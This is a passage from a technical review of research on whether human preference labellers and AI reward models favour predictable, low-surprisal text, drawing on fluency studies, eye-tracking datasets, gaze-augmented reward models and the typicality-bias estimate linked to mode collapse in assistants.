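| Repetition of a character or invented word | Liking | Hard to define outside running text |
| Long synonyms for short words | Author's intelligence | Usually a rise, along with changes in tone and accuracy |

Repetition is the best match for predictability, because a sentence that someone read five minutes ago is far more predictable the second time. The truth effect therefore shows that people believe highly predictable statements more. But repetition also creates a memory, and people may believe a claim because they remember hearing it somewhere. Readers have no such memory of a fluent AI answer they are seeing for the first time.

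Hard-to-read type is the worst match for difficult wording, and findings about its effects are inconsistent. A 2007 study reported that it made people reason more carefully about trick mathematics questions. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. The typefaces did slow people down slightly, so extra reading time need not change how people think about a text.

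Lee and Labroo (2004) manipulated predictability more directly in *The Effect of Conceptual and Perceptual Fluency on Brand Evaluation*. Participants liked a product better when its setting made it easy to anticipate, such as a bottle of beer in an advertisement where a man walks into a bar. They also liked ketchup better after an advertisement for mayonnaise. But predictability made them like a product less when the associations were unpleasant, as when a shampoo for killing lice preceded a hair conditioner.

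Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading Dies in Complexity*, analysed over 30,000 experiments in which *The Washington Post* and Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story. Readers clicked more often on headlines with common words and simpler writing. Common words tend to have lower surprisal, so this result is consistent with a preference for easy reading outside the laboratory. However, readers decide whether to click before they read the story, whereas labellers judge a text after finishing it. In a follow-up experiment, professional writers did not favour the simpler headlines the way other readers did, which is a reason to expect expert and casual labellers to differ.

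People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the easy ones were mostly false, and they then judged new easy statements false more often. Labellers who have seen many fluent but wrong AI answers might similarly come to distrust fluency. Their labels would then show no preference for predictable text, or even a preference against it.

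### When text is too predictable

The most predictable text is repetitive, so liking cannot fall steadily as surprisal rises over the whole range, contrary to a simple version of the fluency account. Surprisal also measures information. Someone who asks for the name of a medicine learns nothing from the reply if they could already predict every word of it.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how ratings change with predictability. They gave GPT-2 the first 20 words of a web text and had it write 30 more tokens. Crowdworkers rated 100 of these continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose as the text became more probable, up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this fall the likelihood trap.

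Every continuation has 30 tokens, so length cannot explain the pattern, and the log-probabilities are easy to convert into average surprisal per token. The table lists these averages for the turning point and five of the paper's examples, assuming natural logarithms.

| Continuation | Log-probability | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the prompt about an American football team | −14 | 0.7 |
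| Repeats the prompt about a telephone menu | −23 | 1.1 |
| Turning point in the ratings | −58 | 2.8 |
| Reasonable sentence about the team | −74 | 3.6 |
| Reasonable sentence about the telephone menu | −86 | 4.1 |
| String of garbled names and addresses | −229 | 11.0 |

The examples at either end of the curve are repetition and gibberish. Readers would reject both regardless of how easy they were to read, and the repetitive text is presumably very easy. The curve therefore gives little evidence about whether people prefer easier text when quality is equal. It does show that a preference for low surprisal, if people have one, is too weak to make up for a lack of new content.

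Two further experiments in the paper address whether probability itself makes text good. In the first, Zhang and colleagues paired continuations that had the same total log-probability but came from different sampling methods. Raters clearly preferred text sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes GPT-2 favour likely words at every step, over text sampled from unaltered GPT-2. The average surprisal in each pair was the same, so something else must explain the preference. It may be how surprisal varies across the text, since a method that avoids unlikely words at each step should produce fewer sharp peaks.

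In the second, they built a sampler that favoured continuations that were probable as a whole but discarded any beyond the turning point. If ratings rose with probability up to that point, this sampler should have done well, but it did worse than every other method they tried. One likely reason is that the best cutoff differs between prompts. A single cutoff removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half of the continuations for others.

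To explain the peak, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that text seems natural when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of the language model, which is the average surprisal of text drawn from that model. They illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of flips is all heads, but a long run of only heads would seem odd, and by the same reasoning the most probable sentence is unusual. For ten flips, all heads has a surprisal of 7.4 bits, while the average is 9.7.

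To test the idea, they collected ratings of stories and news summaries from five people per text, with 200 texts for each of several generation methods and tasks. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than other texts, and the worst-rated texts were mostly far too predictable. Human-written texts, which came first or tied for first in 63% of comparisons, also tended to have surprisal near the entropy.

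However, fewer than 5% of the texts were more surprising than the preferred range, because most generation methods favour probable words. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly evaluate texts above that range. Their data show that excessively predictable text gets poor ratings, but not how fast ratings fall as competent text becomes harder to predict.

Highly predictable text also scored low in newer ratings. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports 300 human ratings on a five-point scale. Text from beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, averaged 2.00, while human text averaged 3.26. Contrastive search can produce text that is much harder to tell from human writing, but its text averaged only 2.30, so moving away from the most probable wording was not enough to earn a good rating.

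### A steady fall or a peak?

These findings suggest an alternative to the simple fluency account. The moderate-surprisal hypothesis holds that people most like text with a middle level of surprisal, which is easy enough to follow but still informative. The mere-exposure curve also peaks in the middle, and an older idea in the psychology of art, associated with Berlyne, holds that people prefer medium novelty and complexity.

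The two accounts make the same prediction for some pairs of answers and opposite predictions for others. Suppose liking peaks at 3 bits per token and falls with the square of the distance from the peak. People would then prefer an answer at 3.5 bits to a less predictable one at 4.5, as the fluency account predicts. But they would also prefer an answer at 2.5 bits to a more predictable one at 1.5. A dataset with equal numbers of these two kinds of pair would show no average preference for predictability, even though surprisal affected every choice.

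The surprisal at which ratings peak may differ between tasks. Originality is of little use in a conversion from miles to kilometres, but someone who asks for a poem may want a lot of it. The peak will also differ between readers, because a specialist can predict text that a beginner cannot.

Comparisons of human and machine writing give some idea of how strong a preference for predictable text could be in normal use. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 native speakers with expertise in language models to judge texts in nine languages. The judges preferred human and machine text about equally often, but strongly favoured machine text when they could not tell which was which. The human texts were more concrete and more varied in length, structure and style, which should make them harder to predict. If the judges had a strong and general preference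 for predictable text, they would have clearly favoured the machine text overall. They may still have had a modest preference that was offset by the human texts' concrete detail, which is a good reason to prefer them.

### Eye movements during answer comparison

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on reading effort and preference labels. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they evaluated AI answers. They took 360 English prompts from OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and chose two answers to each prompt that the volunteers had ranked far apart.

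All the participants had at least a master's degree and a high level of English. Each was assigned 45 prompts and judged 30 of them, so they could skip topics they knew too little about. They read each prompt, read and rated two answers one at a time, and then chose between them. Three people were assigned to each set of prompts. When more than one of them read the same text, the researchers averaged their reading measures. This gave usable data on 326 pairs of answers.

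People spent longer on each word of the rejected answers. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and negative values mean the measurements were lower for the chosen answers. The last column gives effect sizes for measurements that software predicted from the text alone.

| Measure per word | All 326 pairs | 107 unanimous pairs | Predicted by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
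| First fixation duration | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Number of fixations | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.06 (not significant) |

These effects are small. If the differences follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.20 means the rejected answer took longer per word in about 58 of every 100 pairs, where 50 would mean no relationship.

The chosen answers also had more words, with an effect size of 3.37, and slightly longer words (0.63). The effect size for word count is 17 times that for reading time, but the two can't be compared directly because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues calculated them differently. The length effects come from 24 averages, one per participant, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers. The reading effects come from 326 separate pairs, which keep that variation.

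Longer words normally take longer to read, and in these data word length correlated at 0.43 with total reading time. People read the chosen answers faster per word even though those answers had longer words, so word length may have hidden part of the difference. Answer length could have exaggerated it, because people may skim more as an answer goes on, which would lower the average time per word in long answers. Skimming was common, with readers skipping about half of all words. The group with the longest texts (68 words on average) spent 0.47 seconds per word, and the group with the shortest (51 words) spent 0.60, although the groups had different people and prompts.

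Time per word also does not measure total reading effort, because a longer answer can take more time overall even if each word goes quickly. The results therefore do not show that volunteers chose the answers that took less total effort. At most, they fit the idea that people prefer text that reads smoothly and do not mind reading more of it.

The greatest difficulty is that the "chosen" and "rejected" labels came from the original volunteers, not from the readers whose eyes were tracked. The tracked readers made their own choices, which matched the volunteers' labels in only 58% of trials, where 50% would be expected by chance, and in one group the figure was 42%. The study therefore shows that people took slightly longer to read answers that others had rejected, but not that readers rejected the answers they struggled with. Other researchers could test this, because the dataset is public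 and includes the tracked readers' own choices.

Even with matching labels, it would be unclear whether harder reading causes lower ratings. One answer reproduced in the paper contains "Unites states" and "Wikipeda", and typos elsewhere prevented the software from producing readings for several answers. Mistakes like these, or a false claim that makes someone stop and think, slow readers down and are also a fair reason to prefer the other answer. In such cases, the error causes both the extra effort and the rejection, and neither causes the other.

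For first fixations, the software's predictions differed between chosen and rejected answers in the same direction as the human readings, and by about as much. The software had no access to anyone's opinions, so this difference must come from the wording. Total reading time, which includes rereading, separated the answers better in human readers than in the software's predictions, perhaps because it reflects confusion that the software does not predict.

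The paper compares reading times with the attention weights of several language models, which show how strongly a model draws on each word when processing the text. It does not relate reading times to surprisal. Attention weights are not probabilities, so they cannot show whether people read the rejected answers slowly because the words were hard to predict. Surprisal too could be calculated from the published texts.

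People may look longer at images they prefer, so a long look isn't necessarily a sign of dislike. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people choose between pairs of AI-generated pictures. Participants looked at the picture they chose for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, and they fixated on the chosen picture and returned to it more often. In the last second before deciding, their gaze moved towards the picture they were about to pick.

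The two results are compatible because the pictures were side by side, so people could return to the one they favoured, while the answers in OASST-ETC appeared one at a time. But labellers often compare AI answers side by side too. There, a long reading time could reflect either difficulty or interest, so researchers would need to separate the first reading from later visits. The image study also found that people switched between pictures more often when they were unsure (0.38 times a second, against 0.31 when confident). Switching could therefore help to identify close decisions, where ease of reading is most likely to determine the label.

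### Reward models that use gaze

Another line of work feeds reading behaviour into reward models. It began with *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), in which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used predicted eye movements to raise a reward model's accuracy. A frozen program estimates quantities such as total reading time for each token of the prompt and answer. A small neural network converts these estimates into the format of the reward model's word representations. The reward model receives them either alongside those representations or added to them, and is trained as usual.

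Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, changed one step by spreading each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. They did this because readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, and more on the right in languages like English. The width of the spread in each direction is learned during training.

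The table gives results for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The first two rows show the best of six ways of adding gaze.

| Change | Preference data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding predicted gaze to the text | OASST1 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Adding predicted gaze to the text | HelpSteer2 | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Spreading the gaze over nearby tokens | OASST1 | 69.2% | 74.8% |
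| Spreading the gaze over nearby tokens | HelpSteer2 | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Spreading the gaze over nearby tokens | UltraFeedback | 65.7% | 74.2% |

The papers' headline percentages are relative. For example, the rise from 53.3% to 62.4% is 9.1 percentage points, or 17% of the starting value. The starting values are low, given that guessing would score 50%. The training sets in the 2024 study were also small, with only about 6,000 to 6,600 pairs. In the last three rows, the model already used gaze before the change, so those gains don't show how gaze compares with text alone.

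Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, trained assistants with a gaze-informed reward model. Training reached its plateau sooner, after 28 steps instead of 41 in one setup and 29 instead of 53 in another, but the final scores were about the same. They report no gain in the reward model's accuracy. On a related task, *AlEYEgnment* (2025) reports better classification of sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical after training with human and simulated eye movements.

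These gains show that estimates of reading behaviour help to predict which answer people preferred, but they don't show that reading effort influences labellers' choices. Long predicted reading times might help the reward model identify the most important content words, detect typing errors or judge how technical an answer is. The model could even learn to score an answer higher because parts of it take longer to read.

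One of Galliamov and colleagues' methods assumes that people look longer at more important words. It divides an answer's reward among its tokens and gives the largest shares to those with the longest predicted reading times, which are mostly nouns and verbs. The method sped up training about as much as the gaze-informed reward model did, which suggests that reading time isn't mainly a measure of annoyance.

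The program computes predicted gaze from text that the reward model already sees, so it adds no new facts, only a more convenient form of what the text contains. A useful control would replace the gaze estimates with simpler properties, such as word length and frequency, or shuffle the estimates. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would have little to do with reading behaviour.

The experiments by Lee and colleagues hint that smoothing the reading times mattered more than imitating human vision. Spreading the times equally in both directions, which is not how people read English, gave an accuracy of 74.2% on OASST1, close to the 74.8% from the more lifelike version. A fixed spread modelled on human vision gave only 71.5%. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread extended further to the left than to the right.

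The clearest sign is in the UltraFeedback row of the table, which has the largest gain from spreading the gaze. An AI model supplied the preferences in that dataset, so the predicted reading times that helped to forecast its choices must have captured something other than a human labeller's effort.

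## Do preference labels favour predictable text?

A researcher can test whether preference labels favour predictable text without eye-tracking, by using a language model to compute how likely each answer was and checking whether labellers prefer the likelier one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Verbalized Sampling*. They found that people rate likelier answers as more helpful even when the answers are equally correct, and they named this preference typicality bias. They also argue that the bias is a major reason why AI assistants give much the same answer each time someone asks. Their data support the existence of the bias better than they support this explanation.

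### The typicality weight

Zhang and colleagues split the reward that labels reflect into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and r_true is how useful the answer really is. π(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives the answer, so its logarithm is the negative of the answer's total surprisal. The typicality weight α measures how much labellers favour predictable answers, and is zero if they ignore predictability. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

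Estimating α requires pairs of answers with equal true utility. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in HelpSteer, a public Nvidia dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the true utility and helpfulness as the reward, and found 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-likelihood per token with two large base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Zhipu's GLM 4.5.

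With true utility assumed equal, the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference d between the two averages:

P(likelier answer rated more helpful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α d)).

A logistic regression fitted to the ratings gave an α of 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM. Suppose one answer averages 2.4 nats of surprisal per token and the other 2.8. Using the Llama value, the gap of 0.4 gives 0.57 × 0.4 = 0.228, which the logistic function converts to a 55.7% chance that the more predictable answer gets the higher rating.

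In a second version, Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and added the difference in correctness to the regression. The last column of the table is not in their paper but follows from their figures.

| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio for a gap of one standard deviation | One standard deviation, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 matched | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | 0.62 |
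| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 matched | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283 adjusted | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283 adjusted | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | 1.24 |

All of these weights are very unlikely to be due to chance, but their practical size is moderate. In the matched pairs, an answer that leads by one standard deviation wins about 59% of the time. The paper describes the effect as a rise of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that compares an answer one standard deviation behind with one that is one standard deviation ahead. If the gaps follow a normal curve, the likelier answer should win about 57% of all matched pairs. The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique*, a news report on the study, said that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer, which greatly overstates the regression result.

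### The same question in four more datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness rating, so Zhang and colleagues used a simpler measure. They drew 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the more likely one under five smaller base models.

| Base model | TL;DR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.4% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 59.6% |
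| Qwen3 4B | 51.6% | 60.8% | 59.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 56.2% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 58.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4% | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.6% |
| Who labelled | People | People | GPT-4 | Mixed |

The paper's text describes these rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest is 1.6 points above. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so that rate is consistent with no preference.

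Only two of the datasets consist of human judgments. The average rate is about 54% in TL;DR, where people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and nearly 59% in HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so its 59% is not evidence about human readers, and Skywork combines several kinds of label. The datasets that contain AI labels lean at least as strongly as the human ones. A psychological theory of reading effort does not predict this, because GPT-4 does not experience the effort that people do when they read.

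The simpler measure also drops the first test's most valuable feature, its control for correctness. Without that control, even a perfectly fair labeller would score above 50%. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Li ran Qwen2.5 base models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Most of the pairs set a good answer against a flawed one. The better answer was more likely per token in 61% of pairs with the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and in 73% with the largest (7 billion). The share was highest for code, and lower for safety, refusals and answers designed to mislead a judge. Li warns that a response can be more likely without being more useful, safer or more correct.

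In Li's data, larger models picked the preferred answer more often. Zhang and colleagues' data show a weaker trend in the same direction. The larger Llama had a higher rate than the smaller one in all four datasets, and the larger Gemma had a higher rate than the smaller one in three and the same rate in the fourth. Since reading times show the reverse pattern, the trend fits better with the idea that large models capture something about quality than with the idea that labellers avoid effort. However, Qwen3 4B, a small model, has the two highest rates in the table.

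### What else could produce a positive weight?

The first test depends on the assumption that two answers with the same correctness rating are equally useful. HelpSteer's ratings have only five levels, from 0 to 4, so two answers that both get a 3 may contain errors of different seriousness. Correctness is also only one part of usefulness, since an answer can be entirely correct and still be vague, badly organised or beside the point.

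Any such difference that correlates with likelihood will be included in α. If labellers had no typicality bias, but each extra nat per token of log-likelihood came with 0.57 points of real quality that the correctness rating missed, the regression would return the same 0.57. HelpSteer also includes ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so other researchers could add these to the regression and see how much of α remains.

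Likelihood and quality seem hard to separate. In the table of weights above, gaps in likelihood are about twice as wide across all pairs as in pairs matched on correctness, so answers that differ in correctness must also differ much more in likelihood. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in UltraFeedback, which they report in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*. The wider the gap in likelihood per token, the further apart GPT-4 had scored the two answers. This held whichever answer was likelier, so a wide gap indicates a difference in quality but not always which answer is better. Assistants they trained only on wide-gap pairs did slightly better than those trained on the full dataset.

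Length is another possible explanation. In the earlier example of two answers in the same style, the 200-token answer averaged 0.62 nats (0.9 bits) less surprisal per token than the 50-token one, a difference of one standard deviation in the matched pairs. If people preferred the longer answer 59% of the time only because it was longer, the regression would give about the same α. Formatting could have the same effect, because the numbers and headings of a list are easy to predict.

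The correctness ratings could also hide some of the bias. Because ease of reading makes statements seem truer, a fluent answer may get a higher correctness rating than it deserves. Matching on that rating would then pair a fluent answer with a clumsier but more accurate one. If raters give the two equal marks for helpfulness, the regression will show no bias where there is one. The true weight could therefore be higher than 0.57, even though most of the omitted factors would inflate the estimate.

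The regression also assumes that an answer's appeal rises linearly with its log-likelihood. If people most like moderately predictable text, a straight line fitted to ordinary answers will miss the peak. Adding each answer's squared log-likelihood to the regression would test for such a peak. A positive α would not show that raters were saving effort, because nobody timed them. They might prefer familiar wording for other reasons, such as because it seems more professional.

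### Contrary results

Later papers have mostly cited the typicality result instead of testing it again. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), for instance, adopts the term in a study of AI judges. The closest thing to an independent check on human labels is an older paper, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether language models give higher probability to the answers people prefer, with and without dividing by length. The table shows the range of results for seven models with no assistant training, from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters.

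| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred answer likelier per token | Preferred answer likelier as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | Crowdworkers | 50–53% | 46–47% |
| AlpacaFarm | Crowdworkers | 50–54% | 40–42% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | Reddit votes | 41–45% | 24–25% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training set | Reddit votes | 56–58% | 35–36% |

On AlpacaFarm and the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations, the per-token rates are barely above chance, and with 1,000 pairs per dataset the margin of error is about 3 points. The Reddit data are weak evidence either way because the training and test sets point in opposite directions. In a synthetic dataset of answers written by AI models, however, the same seven models gave the preferred answer more probability per token in 82% to 94% of pairs. The result depends heavily on where the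 pairs came from, and there may be no single typicality weight for all human preferences.

The last column mostly reflects length, because labellers usually preferred the longer answer. A researcher who used total likelihood would conclude from the same labels that people dislike predictable text.

More contrary evidence comes from *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to detect pairs whose chosen and rejected answers had been swapped. The researchers swapped 20% of the labels in one dataset and compared the log-perplexity of the two answers in each pair, including the prompt. If labellers strongly favoured predictable text, the differences would lean one way in correctly labelled pairs and the other way in swapped pairs. With Llama 2 7B before any preference training, the differences formed a single bell curve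 centred near zero, and the two groups were indistinguishable. They separated only after the researchers had trained the model on about 50 clean preference pairs.

This rules out a strong preference but not a modest one. With an α of 0.57 and gaps as wide as those in HelpSteer's matched pairs, preferred answers would be more predictable by only about 0.1 nats per token on average. A shift that small is hard to see in a curve several times as wide. Kong and colleagues' method does show that a base model's likelihoods predict individual labels poorly, and that likelihoods become informative mostly through training on preferences.

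The human data support a small average preference for text with higher likelihood per token. This preference is clearest in Nvidia's two datasets and close to zero in some others. It is unknown how much of it would remain after controlling for length and coherence.

### From a lean in the labels to less varied answers

Even a small lean toward predictable text could matter if training amplified it. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this lean to explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained assistants to give a few stock answers where the base model would give many. For example, an assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee can give the same pun each time. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked an assistant to name a US state, it kept naming states like California and Texas.

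Substituting the reward equation into the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × exp(α log π(y | x) / β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

The noise term cancels here too. Since exp(α log π / β) is just π raised to the power α/β, the first two factors combine:

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power. An exponent γ above 1 shifts probability towards the answers that were already more likely. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 2, squaring the proportions and rescaling them gives 66%, 24% and 11%. A larger α or a weaker KL penalty raises the exponent, and in the limit the model tells only the first joke. On this account,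 the loss of variety should be greatest in creative work, where many answers are equally good and typicality decides between them.

Training can pass on a bias in the labels. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO learned the annotators' shared bias in every setting, both with simulated annotators given planted biases and with real annotators who shared a preference for certain lengths and formats. The experiments did not test a bias towards predictable text, and the size of predictability's effect depends on a detail in the derivation.

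### A mismatch of units

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token. The derivation applies it to the log-likelihood of the whole answer, which for a 200-token answer is 200 times as large. The paper does not convert between the two, but the conversion is simple. If the reward contains α times the average, an answer of T tokens adds (α/T) log π(y | x), and for answers of equal length the exponent becomes

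γ = 1 + α / (βT).

With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and T = 200, the paper's printed formula gives an exponent of 6.7, and the converted formula gives 1.03. Neither number appears in the paper, but both follow from its equations and its estimate of α.

The labels show that α applies to the average log-likelihood per token, not to the total. In the example with a gap of 0.4 nats per token, two 200-token answers differ by 80 nats in total. If α applied to the total, the likelier answer would lead by 0.57 × 80 = 45.6 points of reward, and a labeller would prefer the other answer less than once in 10^19 comparisons. The regression put that rate at 44.3%. Chen and colleagues' results for whole texts also count against using the total, since the preferred answers usually had the lower total likelihood.

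The next table applies the converted formula to the three jokes, again with β = 0.1. The last column gives the share of the joke that started at 50%. Under the paper's interpretation, that share would rise to 97% at every length.

| Length of each answer | Exponent γ | Share of the most typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.70 | 97% |
| 5 tokens | 2.14 | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 55% |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 50% |

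The argument is therefore strongest for very short answers, such as the name of a state. Even there, it relies on a guess, because most HelpSteer answers are much longer and raters may not care how predictable a single word is. For a joke of 20 tokens, the estimated bias would make the most likely joke slightly more common, but not enough to produce the same pun five times in a row. For stories and essays, the bias would hardly change the choice between two particular texts.

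A weaker KL penalty makes the effect larger. Diwan and colleagues used β = 0.01 for most of their training runs. At that value, a 200-token answer has an exponent of 1.29, the same as a 20-token answer at β = 0.1. That is still far below 6.7, and the paper's formula would give 58 at β = 0.01.

Even with an exponent of 1.03, the bias can have a large effect, because the exponent multiplies log-likelihoods of several hundred nats. Suppose half of a base model's 200-token answers average 2.8 nats per token, the other half average 2.4, and all are equally useful. With β = 0.1, the reward for typicality multiplies the weight of the more predictable half by exp(0.57 × 0.4 / 0.1), or nearly 10, so after training that half makes up 91% of the output. It still contains an enormous number of different texts, in the same proportions to one another as before. The bias that Zhang and colleagues measured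 could therefore make an assistant's prose markedly more predictable, but it explains much less well why the assistant repeats itself.

These figures also describe perfect training, and real training falls well short of it. Chen and colleagues calculated how often an ideally trained model would give a higher probability to the answer people preferred. For Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaFarm, with probability measured per token, the median over a range of β values was 97%, while the actual model's figure was 53%. Preference training rarely reversed a model's initial ranking of two answers.

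### Other causes of repetition

Typicality bias is one of several competing explanations for mode collapse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) review some of the others in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The KL-regularised objective can favour a narrow set of answers even when the labels are unbiased, and a single score cannot represent groups of people who want different things. They also cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of answers to instructions. This result fits poorly with the typicality explanation, because summarisation is the task where human labels favoured likely text least.

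In their own experiments, Skobelev and colleagues trained models on example answers, without preference data. They compared how often two responses from a model match with how often two responses from real people do. On social surveys, responses from three of the four models initially matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's, and training on enough human responses brought all four models close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' responses initially varied more than people's, and training corrected that too. So training need not narrow a model's answers, and its effect depends heavily on the training data.

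Repeated answers sometimes have a specific source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Such a source can explain the pattern without a general preference for predictable text. The same paper cites evidence that variety falls mainly during preference training, but other studies find the largest drop at different stages in different models.

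Zhang and colleagues' remedy for repetition does not establish its cause either. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. Averaged over the models they tested, this raised a diversity score for jokes from 30.0 to 62.5, while asking only for a list of jokes raised it to 58.8. The method shows that trained assistants can still produce varied answers when prompted for them. But the explanation of why it works depends only on the assistant's answers having lost variety, so it would apply equally well if biased labels had not caused that loss.

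The abstract of the version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, still describes typicality bias as playing "a central role in mode collapse". The measured weight does not support that claim for answers of ordinary length. Researchers could test it directly by training two reward models on the same pairs, one with the original labels and one with labels rebalanced so that the likelier answer wins half the time when both answers are equally good. If assistants trained with the two reward models repeated themselves equally often, something other than typicality bias in the labels would have to be causing the repetition.

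## Do reward models themselves reward predictable text?

Human labels favour predictable text slightly in some datasets and hardly at all in others. A reward model trained on these labels could reproduce, lose or strengthen that bias. It could also favour predictable text for reasons unrelated to the labels. Assistants learn from the reward model's scores, so any bias in the scores matters more than the bias in the labels.

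### Labels, base model or training?

If a reward model gives predictable answers higher scores, it may have accurately learned a bias in the labels. In that case, if the more predictable answer wins 55% of otherwise equal pairs, its score should be only 0.20 points higher.

A second explanation is that reward models inherit the base model's ability to tell probable text from improbable text. A little preference data may be enough to turn that ability into higher scores for probable text.

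The third is that training exaggerates a weak cue. Suppose that 60% of pairs differ in quality, that labellers always choose the better answer in these pairs, and that the better answer is more predictable in 70% of them. In the other 40% of pairs, the answers are equally good and labellers ignore predictability. The more predictable answer then wins 62% of all pairs. A reward model that could detect only predictability would score that answer 0.49 points higher in every pair, including the equal ones, where labellers had no preference. Real reward models also detect quality directly, so the error should be smaller, but it would have the same cause.

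Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would train reward models from different base models on the same labels. The other would keep the base model fixed and rebalance the labels so that the more predictable answer wins half of all pairs.

| Source of the preference | Same labels, new base model | Same base model, rebalanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Stays the same, and matches the labels in size | Disappears |
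| Inheritance | Shifts towards text that the new base model finds likely | Persists, at least until there is a lot of preference data |
| Exaggeration in training | Stays larger than in the labels, though the size may vary | Mostly disappears, because the cue no longer predicts the label |

Changing the base model can miss a bias that both base models share. Llama and Gemma, the open model families from Meta and Google, both assign a higher probability to a fluent sentence than to a scrambled one. If the reward models built on them both inherited a preference for fluent sentences, they would agree, and the preference would seem to come from the labels.

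Reward models do depart from human preferences on other surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on answers that isolated one feature at a time, such as vagueness or a list format. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those for vagueness and for jargon. Either inheritance or exaggeration could explain this gap, but faithful learning of human bias can't easily do so. The result for jargon also fits poorly with a general preference for predictable text, since jargon consists largely of rare words.

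### Scoring every one-word answer

The most direct evidence on word frequency comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for a Llama-based model and 256,000 for a Gemma-based one, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

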